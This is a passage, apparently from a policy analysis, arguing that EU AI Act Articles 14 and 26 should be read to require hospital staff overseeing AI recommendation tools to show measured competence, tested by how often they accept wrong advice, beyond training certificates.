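| Article 26, competent overseers | Whatever training the role needs, plus competence | Unclear |
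| Joint Commission and English recommendations | General and system-specific | Probably |

A stricter reading of Articles 14 and 26 is reasonable. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and oversight that misses half the errors is not very effective. Article 26 lists competence separately from training, which suggests that attending a course does not make someone competent. Pharmacists A and B from the earlier example could hold the same certificate, but A accepted 20% of wrong recommendations and B accepted 80%, so it would be odd to call both competent to oversee the tool.

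However, neither article sets a maximum over-reliance rate or requires anyone to measure one, and Article 26 lets hospitals organise oversight as they see fit within the provider's instructions. An inspector can easily check attendance certificates, but to show that pharmacist B is not competent, the inspector would need B's decisions on a set of right and wrong recommendations, which the hospital has no explicit duty to collect.

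The Commission could settle this without new legislation, because the amended Act requires it to write guidelines on Article 26. The guidelines could recommend that hospitals test overseers on some cases where the advice is right and some where it is wrong, and report the acceptance rate for each separately. These rates would be much better evidence of competence than a certificate, and the hospital would also learn whether its course had worked.
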